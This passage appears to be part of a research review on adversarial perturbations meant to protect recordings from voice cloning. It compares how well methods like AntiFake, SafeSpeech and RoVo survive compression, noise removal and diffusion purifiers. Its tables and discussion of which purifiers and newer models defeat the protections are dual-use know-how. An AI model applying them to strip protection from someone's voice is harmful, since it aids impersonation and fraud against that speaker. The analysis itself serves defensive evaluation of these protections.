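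### What a lossy codec discards

MP3 and AAC encoders split a recording into short frames and store the strength of each frequency in rounded form. The encoder estimates the masking threshold, much as VoiceGuard does, and rounds coarsely enough that the errors approach it. At low bit rates it also drops the highest frequencies. Opus, which many internet calls use, has an extra mode for speech, but it is also designed to place errors where the speech masks them.

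A perturbation below the masking threshold lies in the part of the sound that the compression encoder stores least accurately. Xu's Silence-the-Mimic produces such a perturbation at its strictest setting.

An encoder that stores a frequency component in steps of 0.1 rounds a speech value of 0.52 to 0.5. If a perturbation adds 0.02, the encoder still stores 0.5, and the change is lost. But if the speech value is 0.54, which also rounds to 0.5, the same perturbation raises it to 0.56, which the encoder stores as 0.6. The change is now five times as large. Where the speech is strong, some of the perturbation's effect can therefore remain, mixed with random rounding errors. None remains where the speech is so faint that the encoder stores zero with or without the perturbation.

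*SceneGuard* (2025) argues for this reason that inaudible perturbations are fragile. The results for SafeSpeech look better than that. Zhang and colleagues processed its protected recordings in several ways before fine-tuning BERT-VITS2 on them:

| Processing | Word error rate of the clone | Similarity to the speaker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.204 |
| MP3 compression | 94% | 0.261 |
| Rounding the samples to fewer levels | 91% | 0.238 |
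| Resampling to a lower rate and back | 97% | 0.168 |
| Low-pass filter | 98% | 0.252 |
| Spectral gating (simple noise removal) | 69% | 0.233 |
| DEMUCS (a noise-removal network) | 57% | 0.284 |
| *Unprotected recordings, no processing* | 24% | 0.604 |

After MP3 compression of speech protected by SafeSpeech, speaker similarity rose just above the 0.25 threshold for a successful clone, but the clone's words were still almost entirely wrong. SafeSpeech's perturbation is audible, so much of it probably lies above the masking threshold, where an encoder has to preserve it. These results are therefore weak evidence about perturbations that stay below the masking threshold.

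The experiment also lacks a control model trained on compressed but unprotected recordings. Zhang and colleagues point out that MP3 compression and similar processing damage the speech itself, which makes any clone worse, so we can't tell how much of the remaining failure comes from the perturbation.

The SafeSpeech and SceneGuard experiments tested compression only with MP3, although video platforms mostly deliver sound as AAC or Opus. In RVCBench, Jin and colleagues used all three codecs and a simulated telephone line, but they compressed the finished clones instead of the reference clips. Their results show how a clone sounds after transmission, but not whether a perturbation survives.

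### Resampling and telephone lines

A digital recording can only contain frequencies up to half its sampling rate. Reducing the rate from 24,000 to 16,000 samples per second removes everything above 8,000 Hz, and converting back to the higher rate doesn't restore it. A traditional telephone line passes only about 300 to 3,400 Hz.

Any part of a perturbation outside the remaining frequency range is lost, however loud it was, while the part inside passes through nearly unchanged. How well a perturbation survives a phone call therefore depends on which frequencies the optimisation put it in. A protector who works at a high sampling rate without considering telephones may put much of it above the range.

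Removing high frequencies also removes some of the detail that distinguishes one voice from another, which the attacker needs to copy the speaker. In the SafeSpeech test, resampling lowered the clone's similarity to the speaker from 0.204 to 0.168.

### Through a loudspeaker and a microphone

If someone plays a protected clip x + δ aloud and records it again, the new recording is approximately

y = h ∗ (x + δ) + n = h ∗ x + h ∗ δ + n

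Here h is the combined effect of the loudspeaker, the room and the microphone, n is background noise, and ∗ is convolution, the same weighted sum of recent samples that LiveMask uses to add reverberation. Because h filters the speech and the perturbation alike, the perturbation does not get much quieter relative to the speech. But the protector chose δ for its effect on an encoder, and h ∗ δ may have a different effect. Good speaker encoders are meant to recognise a voice in any room, so re-recording disrupts the perturbation's effect more than it disrupts recognition of the speaker.

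Zhang and colleagues tested SafeSpeech on live speech by playing its perturbation aloud as a volunteer read in a quiet room. A laptop recorded about five seconds at a time, sent each clip to a server and played the resulting perturbation through a loudspeaker. An Android phone 50 centimetres away recorded the voice and perturbation together. With the perturbation at 40 decibels, FishSpeech and XTTS could not clone the voice. At 50 decibels, F5-TTS failed too, and FishSpeech's clone had a similarity of only 0.215. Random noise at the same volumes protected less well.

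This test shows that a perturbation can still work after passing through a loudspeaker and a room. The test is easier than re-recording a protected file, though, because the defender could turn up the perturbation without changing the voice. The system also took about 14 seconds to start, which leaves more than enough unprotected speech for a zero-shot clone.

### Off-the-shelf noise removal

Speech enhancement software is a greater threat to the protection than MP3 compression. The simplest kind, spectral gating, turns down the parts of the spectrogram that are too quiet to be speech. Newer tools estimate the clean speech using neural networks trained on pairs of clean and noise-added recordings. Many perturbations sound like hiss or buzzing, which these networks remove. An attacker can run these tools without knowing about the defence, and a podcaster might use one before publishing.

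In the SafeSpeech test, DEMUCS, one of these networks, recovered over half of the intelligibility that the clone had lost because of the protection, but only about a fifth of the lost similarity to the speaker.

Jin and colleagues ran a similar test with zero-shot models. They protected clips with SPEC, which is the core of SafeSpeech without its limits on audibility, then cleaned the clips with DEMUCS and gave them to the cloning models. Cleaning slightly improved the clones from some models, but in most cases the clones still scored lower on both speaker similarity and predicted naturalness than clones made from the original clips.

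Measurements of the clips help explain this. DEMUCS made them sound much cleaner, raising their predicted quality from 1.40 to 3.23 out of 5, but their similarity to the original speaker fell from 0.59 to 0.51. The network had apparently removed some of the voice along with the noise, or filled in the damaged parts with a more generic voice.

Some of this effect probably comes from the perturbation's loudness rather than its optimisation. The speech carried only about six times as much energy as the perturbation. When Jin and colleagues added random noise at a slightly higher level to unprotected clips, it lowered similarity about as much as SPEC did on several models. With FishSpeech, for example, similarity was 0.47 for clean clips, 0.23 with random noise and 0.21 with SPEC. They did not run DEMUCS on the clips with random noise, so any loud noise might have caused the same lasting damage.

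AntiFake did much worse against enhancement. In *RoVo*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2025) protected 1,090 short clips from 109 speakers with AntiFake and with their own method, also called RoVo, and ran each clip through four enhancers before cloning. The table gives the share of SV2TTS clones rejected by two verifiers, Resemblyzer and ECAPA-TDNN. Without protection, Resemblyzer rejected 0.7% and ECAPA-TDNN rejected 22.4%.

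| Enhancement | AntiFake, Resemblyzer | AntiFake, ECAPA-TDNN | RoVo, Resemblyzer | RoVo, ECAPA-TDNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.4% | 98.4% | 84.9% | 89.2% |
| Spectral masking | 69.5% | 86.3% | 57.3% | 77.1% |
| DeepFilterNet | 16.4% | 65.2% | 58.2% | 79.8% |
| MP-SENet, trained on varied noise | 3.0% | 49.1% | 51.5% | 77.8% |
| MP-SENet, trained on studio speech | 48.7% | 84.0% | 64.7% | 81.5% |

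How much protection survives depends heavily on the attacker's tool, and also on the verifier. On Resemblyzer, one version of MP-SENet removed nearly all of AntiFake's protection, while a differently trained version left about half. Microsoft's commercial verifier still rejected at least 90% of the clones made from enhanced AntiFake clips, for all three cloning models tested. This is partly because that verifier is strict, since it also rejected 18–68% of clones made without any protection.

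### RoVo: regenerating the recording

RoVo tries to leave the enhancer nothing to remove. AntiFake adds a perturbation to the finished sound, so the original speech is still there underneath it. RoVo instead changes a compressed representation of the speech and generates a new recording from it:

x′ = Dec(Enc(x) + δ)

Enc and Dec are the two halves of a neural codec, the type of network that VALL-E uses to turn speech into tokens. Two networks between them refine the representation. Projected gradient descent then changes the refined representation until a speaker encoder places the recording close to another person's voice. Once it is close enough, the optimisation switches to making the change smaller.

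The decoder produces every sample of the new recording, so the changes are part of the speech rather than a layer of noise over it. This makes it hard for an enhancer to separate them from the voice.

RoVo's advantage over AntiFake after enhancement held when Kim and colleagues cloned the voices with Tortoise, a model that neither method had optimised against. They computed the perturbations against three speaker encoders. Before enhancement, Resemblyzer rejected 72% of the clones made from RoVo's clips and 85% of those made from AntiFake's. After enhancement with the stronger version of MP-SENet, it rejected 62% for RoVo and under 5% for AntiFake.

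Enhancement sometimes made RoVo more effective. With YourTTS, DeepFilterNet raised the share of clones that Resemblyzer rejected from 71% to 96%. Kim and colleagues found that DeepFilterNet had distorted the speech instead of restoring it. The distortion still hinders an attacker, but a better enhancer might not cause it.

RoVo greatly reduces recording quality. When Kim and colleagues ran recordings through the neural codec without adding the perturbation, the codec did little harm, and predicted quality was 4.53 out of 5. With the perturbation, predicted quality fell to 2.0–2.9, depending on the target model. AntiFake scored 1.9–2.3 in the same test.

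RoVo also changed the voice itself. Of 100 native English speakers who compared protected clips with real recordings of the same person, only about half found the voices very or somewhat similar. After enhancement, about 80% of listeners found the protected voice somewhat or very different. For SafeSpeech, 98% of listeners judged the speaker to be the same. A clone made from a clip that no longer sounds like its owner won't sound like the owner either, so part of RoVo's robustness comes from altering the voice the user wanted to keep.

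### SceneGuard: background sound that people expect

*SceneGuard* gives up on hiding the perturbation. It adds ordinary background sound that suits the recording, such as traffic to speech recorded in a street, on the theory that codecs preserve audible sound and that listeners accept it. A classifier or the user identifies the setting, and the software picks a matching clip n from a library of 50,000 recordings of airports, parks, buses and other urban places. The protected recording is

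x′(t) = x(t) + γ · m(t) · n(t)

The optimisation chooses the overall loudness γ and a mask m(t) between 0 and 1, which sets how much of the sound to add at each moment. It looks for the combination that makes the recording least similar to the original speaker, while keeping the energy of the speech 10 to 100 times that of the added sound. This takes 10–15 seconds per recording on a graphics card.

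The protection is very weak. The protected recordings still had a similarity of 0.945 to the originals, a figure the researchers used as a stand-in for the result instead of training a cloning model on the recordings. In a zero-shot test, the average similarity of the clones fell only from 0.618 to 0.588. The share of clones above 0.7 fell from 20% to 13%, a difference of one clone in fifteen.

*SceneGuard* reports that common processing maintains or even strengthens the protection. The protected recordings' similarity to the originals was 0.937 before processing, about 0.90 after MP3 compression, 0.704 after a filter removed everything above 3,400 Hz, and 0.688 after resampling to 8,000 samples per second. But filtering would also make an unprotected recording less similar to the original, and the experiment didn't test this. The extra protection may just be the effect of the filter.

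The researchers removed noise only by spectral subtraction, which assumes steady noise, and this lowered similarity to 0.745. They suggest that enhancers leave background sound in place when it fits the scene. That is doubtful for neural enhancers, which are commonly trained on speech recorded in streets, cafés and cars, and can probably recognise traffic as noise more easily than an unfamiliar adversarial pattern.

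Speech remained easy to understand, with a word error rate of 3.6%, but PESQ fell to about 2.0 out of 4.5. The user thus gets a noticeably noisier recording with little protection.

### Practising on simulated distortions

A protector can also prepare a perturbation for the handling it will meet. *Expectation over transformation* is an optimisation method that measures success on distorted copies of the recording instead of on the recording itself:

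maximise the average over t of D(E(t(x + δ)), E(x)), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε

Each t is a random distortion, such as MP3 compression at some bit rate, a telephone filter or the echo of a particular room. In every round, the protector draws a few distortions, applies them to the current protected recording, and computes the gradient through both the distortion and the speaker encoder. The simulated distortion must therefore let gradients through. Rounding in a codec blocks gradients because a tiny change to the input usually leaves the output the same, so the protector has to replace the rounding with a smooth approximation.

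The method moves the perturbation to where it is likely to survive. Suppose a perturbation above 4 kHz shifts the embedding of a clean recording by 3 units but has no effect after a phone call, while one below 4 kHz shifts it by 2 units in either case. Optimising on the clean recording alone results in a high-frequency perturbation. If half of the simulated copies pass through a phone line, the high-frequency perturbation shifts the embedding by 1.5 units on average and the low-frequency one by 2, so the optimisation results in the low-frequency one. The shift on clean copies is then a third smaller, but it remains after a phone call.

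To keep its original strength on clean copies as well, the perturbation would have to be larger and more audible. The method also takes longer. If AntiFake averaged over ten distortions in each round, its processing time could rise from 197 seconds to more than half an hour per recording.

Enkidu simulates only a limited set of distortions during optimisation. Its random shifts and gaps prepare the pattern for misalignment but not for a codec or an enhancer. The SafeSpeech, RoVo and SceneGuard experiments don't compare perturbations optimised with and without simulated distortions, so they don't show how much the simulation would help.

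Simulating distortions when creating the perturbation also helps only against distortions that resemble the simulated ones, and protection that works well on average can still fail completely against one of them. That may be acceptable for a platform's routine compression, which the protector can predict. It is less reassuring against someone who tries several tools and keeps the best clone, or who rebuilds the speech with a generative model, a form of the purification that Fan and colleagues study.

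## Can an attacker deliberately remove the protection?

An attacker can use a purifier designed to remove adversarial perturbations, whereas speech enhancement software weakens a protective perturbation only as a side effect. The most effective purifiers are generative models trained on clean speech. They rebuild a protected recording so that it resembles natural speech.

### Why removal is possible

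A perturbation works because thousands of tiny changes all push a speaker encoder in the same direction. Natural recordings almost never contain this pattern, so a model of natural speech assigns it a very low probability. When the model regenerates the recording, it tends to remove the perturbation while preserving the speech.

Many of these purifiers are diffusion models, which generate sound by removing noise step by step. *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026) divides the process into two stages. The first mixes the recording x with random noise ε, where a is a number between 0 and 1:

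z = √a · x + √(1 − a) · ε

In the second stage, the model removes the noise from z. If the recording contains a perturbation δ, z also contains √a · δ. When the noise is much louder than δ, it masks the fine pattern of δ, and the model removes most of δ along with the noise.

A purifier that adds too little noise leaves the perturbation in place, but one that adds too much also drowns out details of the voice, which its model then replaces with plausible but generic ones. Fan and colleagues found both problems in earlier purifiers, most of which were built to protect speech classifiers. A cloning model needs fine detail, whereas a classifier can recognise a spoken command from coarse features. Purification moved the embeddings of different speakers closer together and made the recordings sound muffled.

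Fan and colleagues therefore added a second generative model that restores the lost detail, guided by the words in the recording, which perturbations aimed at the speaker's identity leave mostly intact. They trained this model on clean recordings and purified versions of them, without any protected examples, so the attacker does not need to know which protection the speaker used.

An attacker also doesn't need to recover the original recording exactly. *A Study of the Removability of Speaker-Adversarial Perturbations* measured a verifier's equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where it wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects speakers equally often. For men's voices, the rate was 1.2% on original recordings and 57% on perturbed ones. Adding random noise lowered it to 13%, although it moved the recordings further from the originals. A denoiser trained on pairs of original and perturbed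 recordings brought them closer to the originals but lowered the error rate only to 31%. On a verifier that the perturbation had not targeted, adding noise and denoising worked about equally well.

### How many clones passed after purification

Fan and colleagues tested purification on five sentences from each of 25 speakers. They cloned the voices with three text-to-speech models (YourTTS, SV2TTS and Tortoise) and three voice conversion models (DiffVC, OpenVoice and SeedVC). Of the 750 clones made from unprotected recordings, they kept the 739 that at least one of two verifiers accepted as the real speaker. They then cloned the same voices from recordings protected with Attack-VC, VoiceGuard or AntiFake, with and without purification.

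Each cell gives the share of clones that passed an x-vector verifier, then the share that passed Resemblyzer.

| Defence | No purification | Best earlier purifier | Fan and colleagues' purifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| AntiFake | 15%, 16% | 40%, 45% | 66%, 76% |
| Attack-VC | 11%, 11% | 73%, 78% | 75%, 86% |
| VoiceGuard | 4%, 4% | 66%, 71% | 72%, 83% |
| All three | 10%, 10% | 60%, 65% | 71%, 82% |

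AntiFake has the highest figures without purification because its average includes two models whose encoders it did not cover. It held up best against the earlier purifier, blocking more than half of the clones. With the next purifier, two-thirds to three-quarters of the clones got through, so a protector who had tested only the earlier one could have overestimated AntiFake's protection.

After filtering, smoothing or similar simple processing, at most about a quarter of the clones got through on average. The second generative model also did poorly without the first, at 35% and 37%. Guidance from the words made little difference, since the purifier still reached 70% and 79% without it.

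Purification worked somewhat better for men than for women, with 86% of men's clones passing Resemblyzer compared with 80% of women's. Fan and colleagues suggest that women's voices contain more high-frequency sound, which is harder to separate from the perturbation. The purifier, trained on English, also worked on a small set of Russian recordings protected with Attack-VC, raising the share of DiffVC clones that passed from 21% to 98%.

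Other researchers have found similar weaknesses. *TTS-Guard* (2026), which proposes a way to prove ownership of a text-to-speech model, reports that the same purifier cut AntiFake's protection rate from 97% to 41%. Help Net Security's *Voice cloning defenses are easier to undo than expected* describes VocalBridge, a purifier that an attacker can train on a small set of recordings of unrelated people. Adding information about the structure of the speech raised VocalBridge's recovery rate by more than 10 percentage points in several cases, a larger gain than Fan and colleagues saw from a similar addition.

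### Optimising against the purifier

A protector who expects purification can include the purifier p in the optimisation:

maximise the average of D(E(p(x + δ)), E(x)) over the purifier's random noise, with |δᵢ| ≤ ε

Here D is again the distance between two embeddings, and E is the speaker encoder. This is *adaptive protection*, the protector's counterpart to an adaptive attack. Fan and colleagues gave the protector full access to the purifier and the cloning model, which is far more than a real protector would have. When they tested Attack-VC on DiffVC, over 80% of the clones still passed Resemblyzer after purification. Without the adaptation, 93.5% passed, so adapting to the purifier blocked at most about 13 more clones in every hundred.

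The optimisation requires a gradient, which measures how a small change to the recording would affect the purified result. Backpropagation calculates it by working backwards through every step of the purifier and multiplying the effects together. Over 30 steps, a gradient that shrinks by a fifth at each step falls to about a thousandth of its original size, while one that grows by a fifth at each step increases more than 200-fold. The computer also has to store the intermediate results of every step, and six seconds of speech at 16 kHz has 96,000 samples, compared with about 1,000 pixels in the small images used in many purification studies.

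The purifier also uses fresh noise on each run, so a perturbation that survives one run may not survive the next. The protector can average the gradient over several runs, as in expectation over transformation, but each extra run adds computation.

Fan and colleagues tried two ways around these problems. The first runs the whole purifier forwards but calculates the gradient as if the purifier returned the recording unchanged. This simplified gradient can be wrong. For example, if a purifier removes every change above 4 kHz, the true gradient at those frequencies is zero, but the simplified one still leads the protector to make changes there, which wastes part of the limited perturbation. Averaging over more runs doesn't correct this error because it occurs in every run, which may be why averaging over 15 runs worked little better than using one.

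The second method calculates the gradient more accurately without storing every step. But Fan and colleagues applied it only to the first stage of their purifier, so the protector did not account for the model that restores detail.

### Is adaptive protection hopeless?

Research on image classifiers suggests that a stronger protector could do better against purifiers. The roles are reversed there, with the attacker adding the perturbation and a purifier serving as one possible defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen published defences, nearly all of which had already been tested against adaptive attacks by their creators. They broke all thirteen, using attacks that were consistently simpler than the creators' own. A defence can thus look strong merely because nobody has yet optimised properly against it, and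 the same could be true of a purifier.

Fan and colleagues acknowledge that image researchers have successfully optimised perturbations against diffusion purifiers. They suggest that protectors could adapt those methods to speech, for example by processing long recordings in chunks. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (Yang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports image perturbations that still work after purification. The adaptive test on voices covered only one cloning model and Attack-VC, a method from 2020, so it is weak evidence that no perturbation can survive purification.

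According to Help Net Security, protectors in the VocalBridge study who knew the cleaning process still could not reliably stop recovery of the voice, and verifiers accepted more than 75% of the cleaned samples in some cases.

The protector also has to act first, which is a more lasting problem than difficult gradients. Tramèr and colleagues could study each finished defence before attacking it, and a perturbation that defeats today's best purifier may still fail against next year's. Purifiers also have room to improve, since Fan and colleagues' version used no information about the cloning model.

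### How well have newer defences been tested?

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one designed after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of it and limited only by the stated threat model. It also recommends trying several attacks and counting the best result for each example. By that measure, Fan and colleagues' averages of 71% and 82% are low estimates, because an attacker could purify the same clip in several ways and keep the best clone.

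Tramèr and colleagues add that testing a defence against a list of known attacks is not enough. A common mistake in the evaluations they studied was to reuse an attack that had defeated an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. No single attack would have worked on all thirteen defences they examined.

These standards apply to SafeSpeech and the defences that followed it. One of the latest, *MUTE* (2026), perturbs speech so that others cannot use it to animate a talking face.

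| Defence | What the testers tried | Was it designed for this defence? | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeSpeech | Denoisers, a diffusion purifier, recovery by repeated queries, adversarial training | Partly | Its creators |
| SPEC, the core of SafeSpeech | One general denoiser | No | Jin and colleagues |
| RoVo | Speech enhancers | No | Its creators |
| SceneGuard | Ordinary processing and simple noise removal | No | Its creators |
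| Silence-the-Mimic | Four simple operations, on one cloning model | No | Xu |
| MUTE | Ordinary processing, a general denoiser and an existing purifier | Only slightly | Its creators |

SafeSpeech has undergone the widest range of tests. Zhang and colleagues ran their protected recordings through the diffusion purifier that had performed best among earlier methods in Fan and colleagues' comparison, then fine-tuned a model on the output. The clone's word error rate fell only from 100% to 86%, and its similarity to the speaker rose only from 0.204 to 0.227. SafeSpeech's perturbation may therefore be harder to remove than AntiFake's, but the two results are not directly comparable because Fan and colleagues retrained the purifier on audiobook speech and tested zero-shot cloning rather than fine-tuning.

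Zhang and colleagues also tried to reverse the protection by repeatedly adjusting a recording according to feedback on its naturalness and on how well a speaker recognition system identified the voice. After 50,000 queries, the similarity of a FishSpeech clone rose from 0.168 to 0.252, just above their threshold for a successful clone. The similarity was 0.561 for the unprotected recording. They tried this on only one recording, so the result is weak evidence of how often such an attack would work.

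The test closest to an adaptive attack was adversarial training, which used SafeSpeech's own objective against it. Most of the other tests used existing tools, and none used a purifier designed or retrained to remove SafeSpeech's perturbation. Jin and colleagues provide a useful outside check, but they conclude only that "naive denoising" is generally insufficient, and a determined attacker would try stronger methods.

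Xu reports that, for Silence-the-Mimic, verifiers still rejected over 90% of the clones after the simple operations. This is limited evidence that the protection can withstand deliberate removal, because Fan and colleagues found that similar operations also failed against defences that their purifier largely defeated.

*MUTE* places its perturbation where the speech is loud, so that removing it should also damage the voice. It reports that the protection survived WavePurifier, an existing diffusion method. In Fan and colleagues' comparison, however, WavePurifier let only 42% and 39% of clones through, well below the best earlier method. *MUTE* also reports that restricting each purifier to the main frequencies of speech made almost no difference. *MUTE*'s tests measured how well the lips in the generated video matched the sound, so they don't show whether someone could still clone the voice.

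### Does protection at least raise the attacker's costs?

*Preemptive defense against re-identification attacks on voice anonymization via adversarial perturbation* (2026) argues that a perturbation makes an attack harder even if the attacker can remove it. The attackers in this study try to identify the people behind disguised voices. Most of the purifiers it tested weakened the perturbation but also distorted the speech, which made the attack less effective.

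Removing the protection before cloning a voice adds little processing time per recording. Fan and colleagues' purifier takes about 1.4 seconds to process each second of audio on a professional graphics card, far less than AntiFake takes to protect the same audio. Building a good purifier takes much more skill and computing power, but one that works for any speaker has to be built only once.

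## Does the protection hold against models its makers never saw?

A speaker has to choose a perturbation before knowing which model an attacker will use, but Fan et al. and Xu mostly tested perturbations on models that the protector had full access to. These tests show how well a perturbation works when the protector has correctly guessed the attacker's model.

AntiFake is meant to work without that guess, since it optimises against several encoders at once. In Fan and colleagues' tests, only 2–6% of the clones passed one verifier on the four models whose encoders AntiFake could optimise against. On two models whose encoders it could not use, 43% (OpenVoice) and 33% (SeedVC) passed. The perturbation still blocked more than half of the clones on these two models, but the attacker's chance of success was roughly ten times higher. Some of SeedVC's resistance comes from its design, because Attack-VC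 and VoiceGuard failed on it even with full access. The OpenVoice result is therefore a better measure of how much protection is lost when the guess is wrong.

### Does optimisation beat random noise?

In a much broader test, Jin and colleagues protected audiobook recordings with Enkidu, POP and SafeSpeech and gave them to 18 open-source cloning models. They had computed POP and SafeSpeech against another model, BERT-VITS2, and Enkidu against a speaker-recognition model, so none of the 18 had been used to compute the perturbations.

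As a control, they also added random (Gaussian) noise to the same recordings. Any loud enough noise makes a voice harder to copy, so an optimised perturbation has to protect better than random noise to justify the computation.

The table shows the average share of clones that the verifier ECAPA-TDNN accepted as the real speaker. It covers 16 of the models, all but ZipVoice and Qwen3-TTS.

| Model family | No protection | Random noise | Enkidu | POP | SafeSpeech |
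|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech tokens generated one by one (6 models) | 90% | 48% | 65% | 56% | 49% |
| Diffusion, flow matching or separate modules (7 models) | 77% | 29% | 52% | 70% | 34% |
| Hybrids (3 models) | 95% | 70% | 76% | 89% | 59% |

Enkidu did worse than random noise in every family. On each of the 18 models, clones made from speech protected by Enkidu were also closer to the real speaker than clones made from the noise control. Enkidu should have had an advantage, since its surrogate came from SpeechBrain, the same software library as the verifier that scored the clones.

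SafeSpeech did about as well as random noise. Across 17 models, the clones' similarity to the speaker was lower with SafeSpeech than with noise on eight, higher on eight and equal on one. Seven of those differences were 0.01, which is about the size of the statistical error. The exceptions were the hybrids CosyVoice 2, GLM-TTS and MGM-Omni, where SafeSpeech reduced similarity by 0.05–0.06 more than noise did. Random noise had little effect on most of these models, which may have left more room for SafeSpeech's optimised pattern to make a difference.

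The comparison is somewhat unfair to the optimised methods because the random noise was louder. It had more than twice the energy of SafeSpeech's perturbation and about one and a half times that of Enkidu's. SafeSpeech achieved a similar effect with less energy, so its optimisation had some benefit. But users care about how a recording sounds, and SafeSpeech's protected recordings scored only slightly better than the noisy ones, with a predicted quality of 1.48 out of 5 against 1.39. A fairer test would match the noise to each method's loudness or sound quality.

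POP needs such a control most, since its perturbation had only about a twelfth of the noise's energy. Its effect also varied widely between models, which the averages obscure. FishSpeech and MOSS-TTSD produced unintelligible speech from POP's recordings, with word error rates of 100% and 113%, and almost none of their clones passed. On most other models, POP lowered similarity by 0.05 or less. These results may not apply to the original POP, which lowers only the reconstruction loss, because Jin and colleagues describe their version as raising several of the surrogate's training losses.

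These results show that a fall in similarity is weak evidence for a method unless the researchers also report the effect of ordinary noise. They don't show that optimisation is useless against unseen models in general, because the test covered only zero-shot cloning, while POP and SafeSpeech were designed mainly to disrupt fine-tuning. The test also didn't include AntiFake.

With SafeSpeech's protection, 36% of F5-TTS's clones passed the verifier, compared with 73% of IndexTTS's. An attacker who gets a poor clone from F5-TTS can download IndexTTS and try again.

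### Why time favours the attacker

The models available today are only part of the problem, because a clip published today may still be online in ten years. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2022) set out the consequences for photographs in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*. Their argument applies to speech in much the same way:

1. The speaker cannot change the perturbation in a copy that someone else has saved.
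2. The attacker can keep that copy and wait.
3. Cloning models and purifiers keep changing.
4. The attacker needs only one of them to work.

If all four are true, the perturbation has to defeat every tool that appears for as long as the voice is worth copying.

The first premise is hard to dispute for saved copies. The second depends on how long a recording stays useful. An adult's voice usually changes slowly, so a clip several years old may still deceive a relative. Waiting also requires almost no effort from the attacker, since audio files are small and other people develop the new models.

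Jin and colleagues' results give some evidence that newer models are harder to mislead, which helps the attacker. Besides the 18 main models, they tested Fish Audio S2, a newer model from the developer of FishSpeech, and MOSS-TTS v1.5, a relative of MOSS-TTSD. The table again shows the share of clones that the verifier accepted.

| Model | No protection | Random noise | Enkidu | POP | SafeSpeech |
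|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FishSpeech | 91% | 45% | 67% | 0% | 47% |
| Fish Audio S2 | 95% | 74% | 83% | 92% | 68% |
| MOSS-TTSD v0.7 | 88% | 48% | 65% | 4% | 47% |
| MOSS-TTS v1.5 | 95% | 68% | 81% | 89% | 69% |

The later models were only slightly better at cloning from clean recordings but much better at cloning from protected ones. POP went from blocking nearly everything to blocking almost nothing. The later models were also less affected by random noise, so their developers may have defeated the perturbations unintentionally by making the models work with poor recordings. A third pair, Higgs Audio and Higgs TTS 3, seems to show an even larger change, with acceptance under SafeSpeech rising from 54% to 86%, but that figure is doubtful because the altered clips may not have reached Higgs TTS 3 properly. In another test, its similarity score stayed at 0.29 however loud an interfering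 voice in the clip was.

This trend is likely to continue because honest users also want it. Someone who has lost their voice may have only noisy home videos to clone it from. Jin and colleagues recommend that developers train models on noisy recordings and build speaker encoders that resist noise. They acknowledge the tension with protection and ask researchers to distinguish natural noise from protective perturbations. But training a model to ignore natural noise may well make it better at ignoring protective perturbations too.

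The fourth premise is that the attacker can recognise a successful clone. This is easy because the protected clip still sounds like the speaker, so the attacker can compare each clone with it by ear.

### How quickly the odds add up

Suppose 20 new cloning models or purifiers appear over the next few years, and each has an independent 10% chance of defeating a given perturbation. The chance that the perturbation survives all of them is

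0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12

If failures are independent, a perturbation that is 90% reliable against each of 20 tools would fail against at least one of them 88% of the time. Even with a 3% chance of failure per tool, it would protect against all 20 only 54% of the time.

However, the tools are unlikely to be independent, because developers train on overlapping speech data, reuse one another's encoders and copy successful designs. A perturbation that has resisted ten tools probably has some property that will help it resist the eleventh. In the extreme case, all 20 tools would succeed or fail together, and the perturbation would survive 90% of the time.

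A case in between is more realistic. Suppose half of all perturbations are sturdy, with a 2% chance of failing against each tool, and half are fragile, with an 18% chance. The average chance is still 10%, but now

½ × 0.98²⁰ + ½ × 0.82²⁰ ≈ 0.34

so about a third survive. Nearly all of the survivors are sturdy ones. This gives researchers a reason to test a perturbation on many different models, because each one it resists makes it more likely to be sturdy.

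If a protection method becomes popular, people will build purifiers specifically to remove it, and its chance of failing against each tool could then be far above 10%. A person with many protected recordings online also gives the attacker many attempts, since a good clone may need only one clip whose protection fails.

### What happened to protected images

Image protection has been in public use longer. Fawkes and LowKey alter photographs of faces so that a recognition system trained on them fails to recognise the same person in unaltered photos. People had downloaded Fawkes more than 500,000 times when Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested both tools. They found that a company with access to the protection tool could train a model to resist it. They also found that a company that knew nothing about the perturbations could overcome the protection of photos it had already collected by waiting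 for better computer vision models. This second finding is the closest precedent for the argument about time, because the perturbed photos stayed the same while recognition improved.

Protections for artists failed against methods that were already widely available. Tools such as Glaze perturb a painting to stop an image generator trained on it from imitating the artist's style. *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (Hönig, Rando and colleagues, 2024) tested several popular tools against simple image processing. In its user study, this processing defeated all of the protections.

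In *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) trained a network to detect protected images and remove the perturbations. The network was 99.98% accurate at detecting images protected by Nightshade, a tool intended to corrupt the training of image generators. Training on one protection tool also helped it against tools it had not been trained on. Protection tools can therefore share weaknesses, so a single removal tool may defeat several of them.

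These studies don't prove the same will happen with speech. The first two share two authors, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, so they are not fully independent. There are also more restoration tools for images than for speech, and the ear and the eye may tolerate different kinds of change. But the argument about time doesn't depend on the data being images, and purifiers trained on clean speech already remove much of the protection from several voice defences.

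### What temporary protection is worth

A perturbation that will eventually fail can still deter a scammer who wants to clone thousands of voices. When unprotected recordings are easy to find, the scammer may not bother to purify each protected clip or try a second model. This mainly moves the harm to people without protection, and the benefit shrinks as protection becomes common and attackers routinely purify clips. The perturbation offers little to a politician or an executive whose voice an attacker would spend an afternoon trying to clone.

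Protection may also only need to last until the recording loses its value to an attacker. A perturbation that holds for a month could prevent a fake announcement in the last weeks of an election campaign, if the attacker has no older recordings of the candidate. It is less useful against family scams, because a parent will recognise a child's voice for decades.

A video platform could help by keeping the original recording and replacing the public version whenever a better protection method appears. This weakens the first premise for anyone who downloads the clip after the update, but not for those who already have a copy. The platform would also have to store the clean originals securely. Someone who saved several versions could more easily separate the perturbations from the voice, because the speech would be the same in each version while the perturbations differed.

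A perturbation that changes the features all good encoders rely on could also work on models that do not exist yet. This is the most hopeful reply, and it extends AntiFake's reasoning about shared features. AntiFake's partial success on OpenVoice and its results on ElevenLabs support it.

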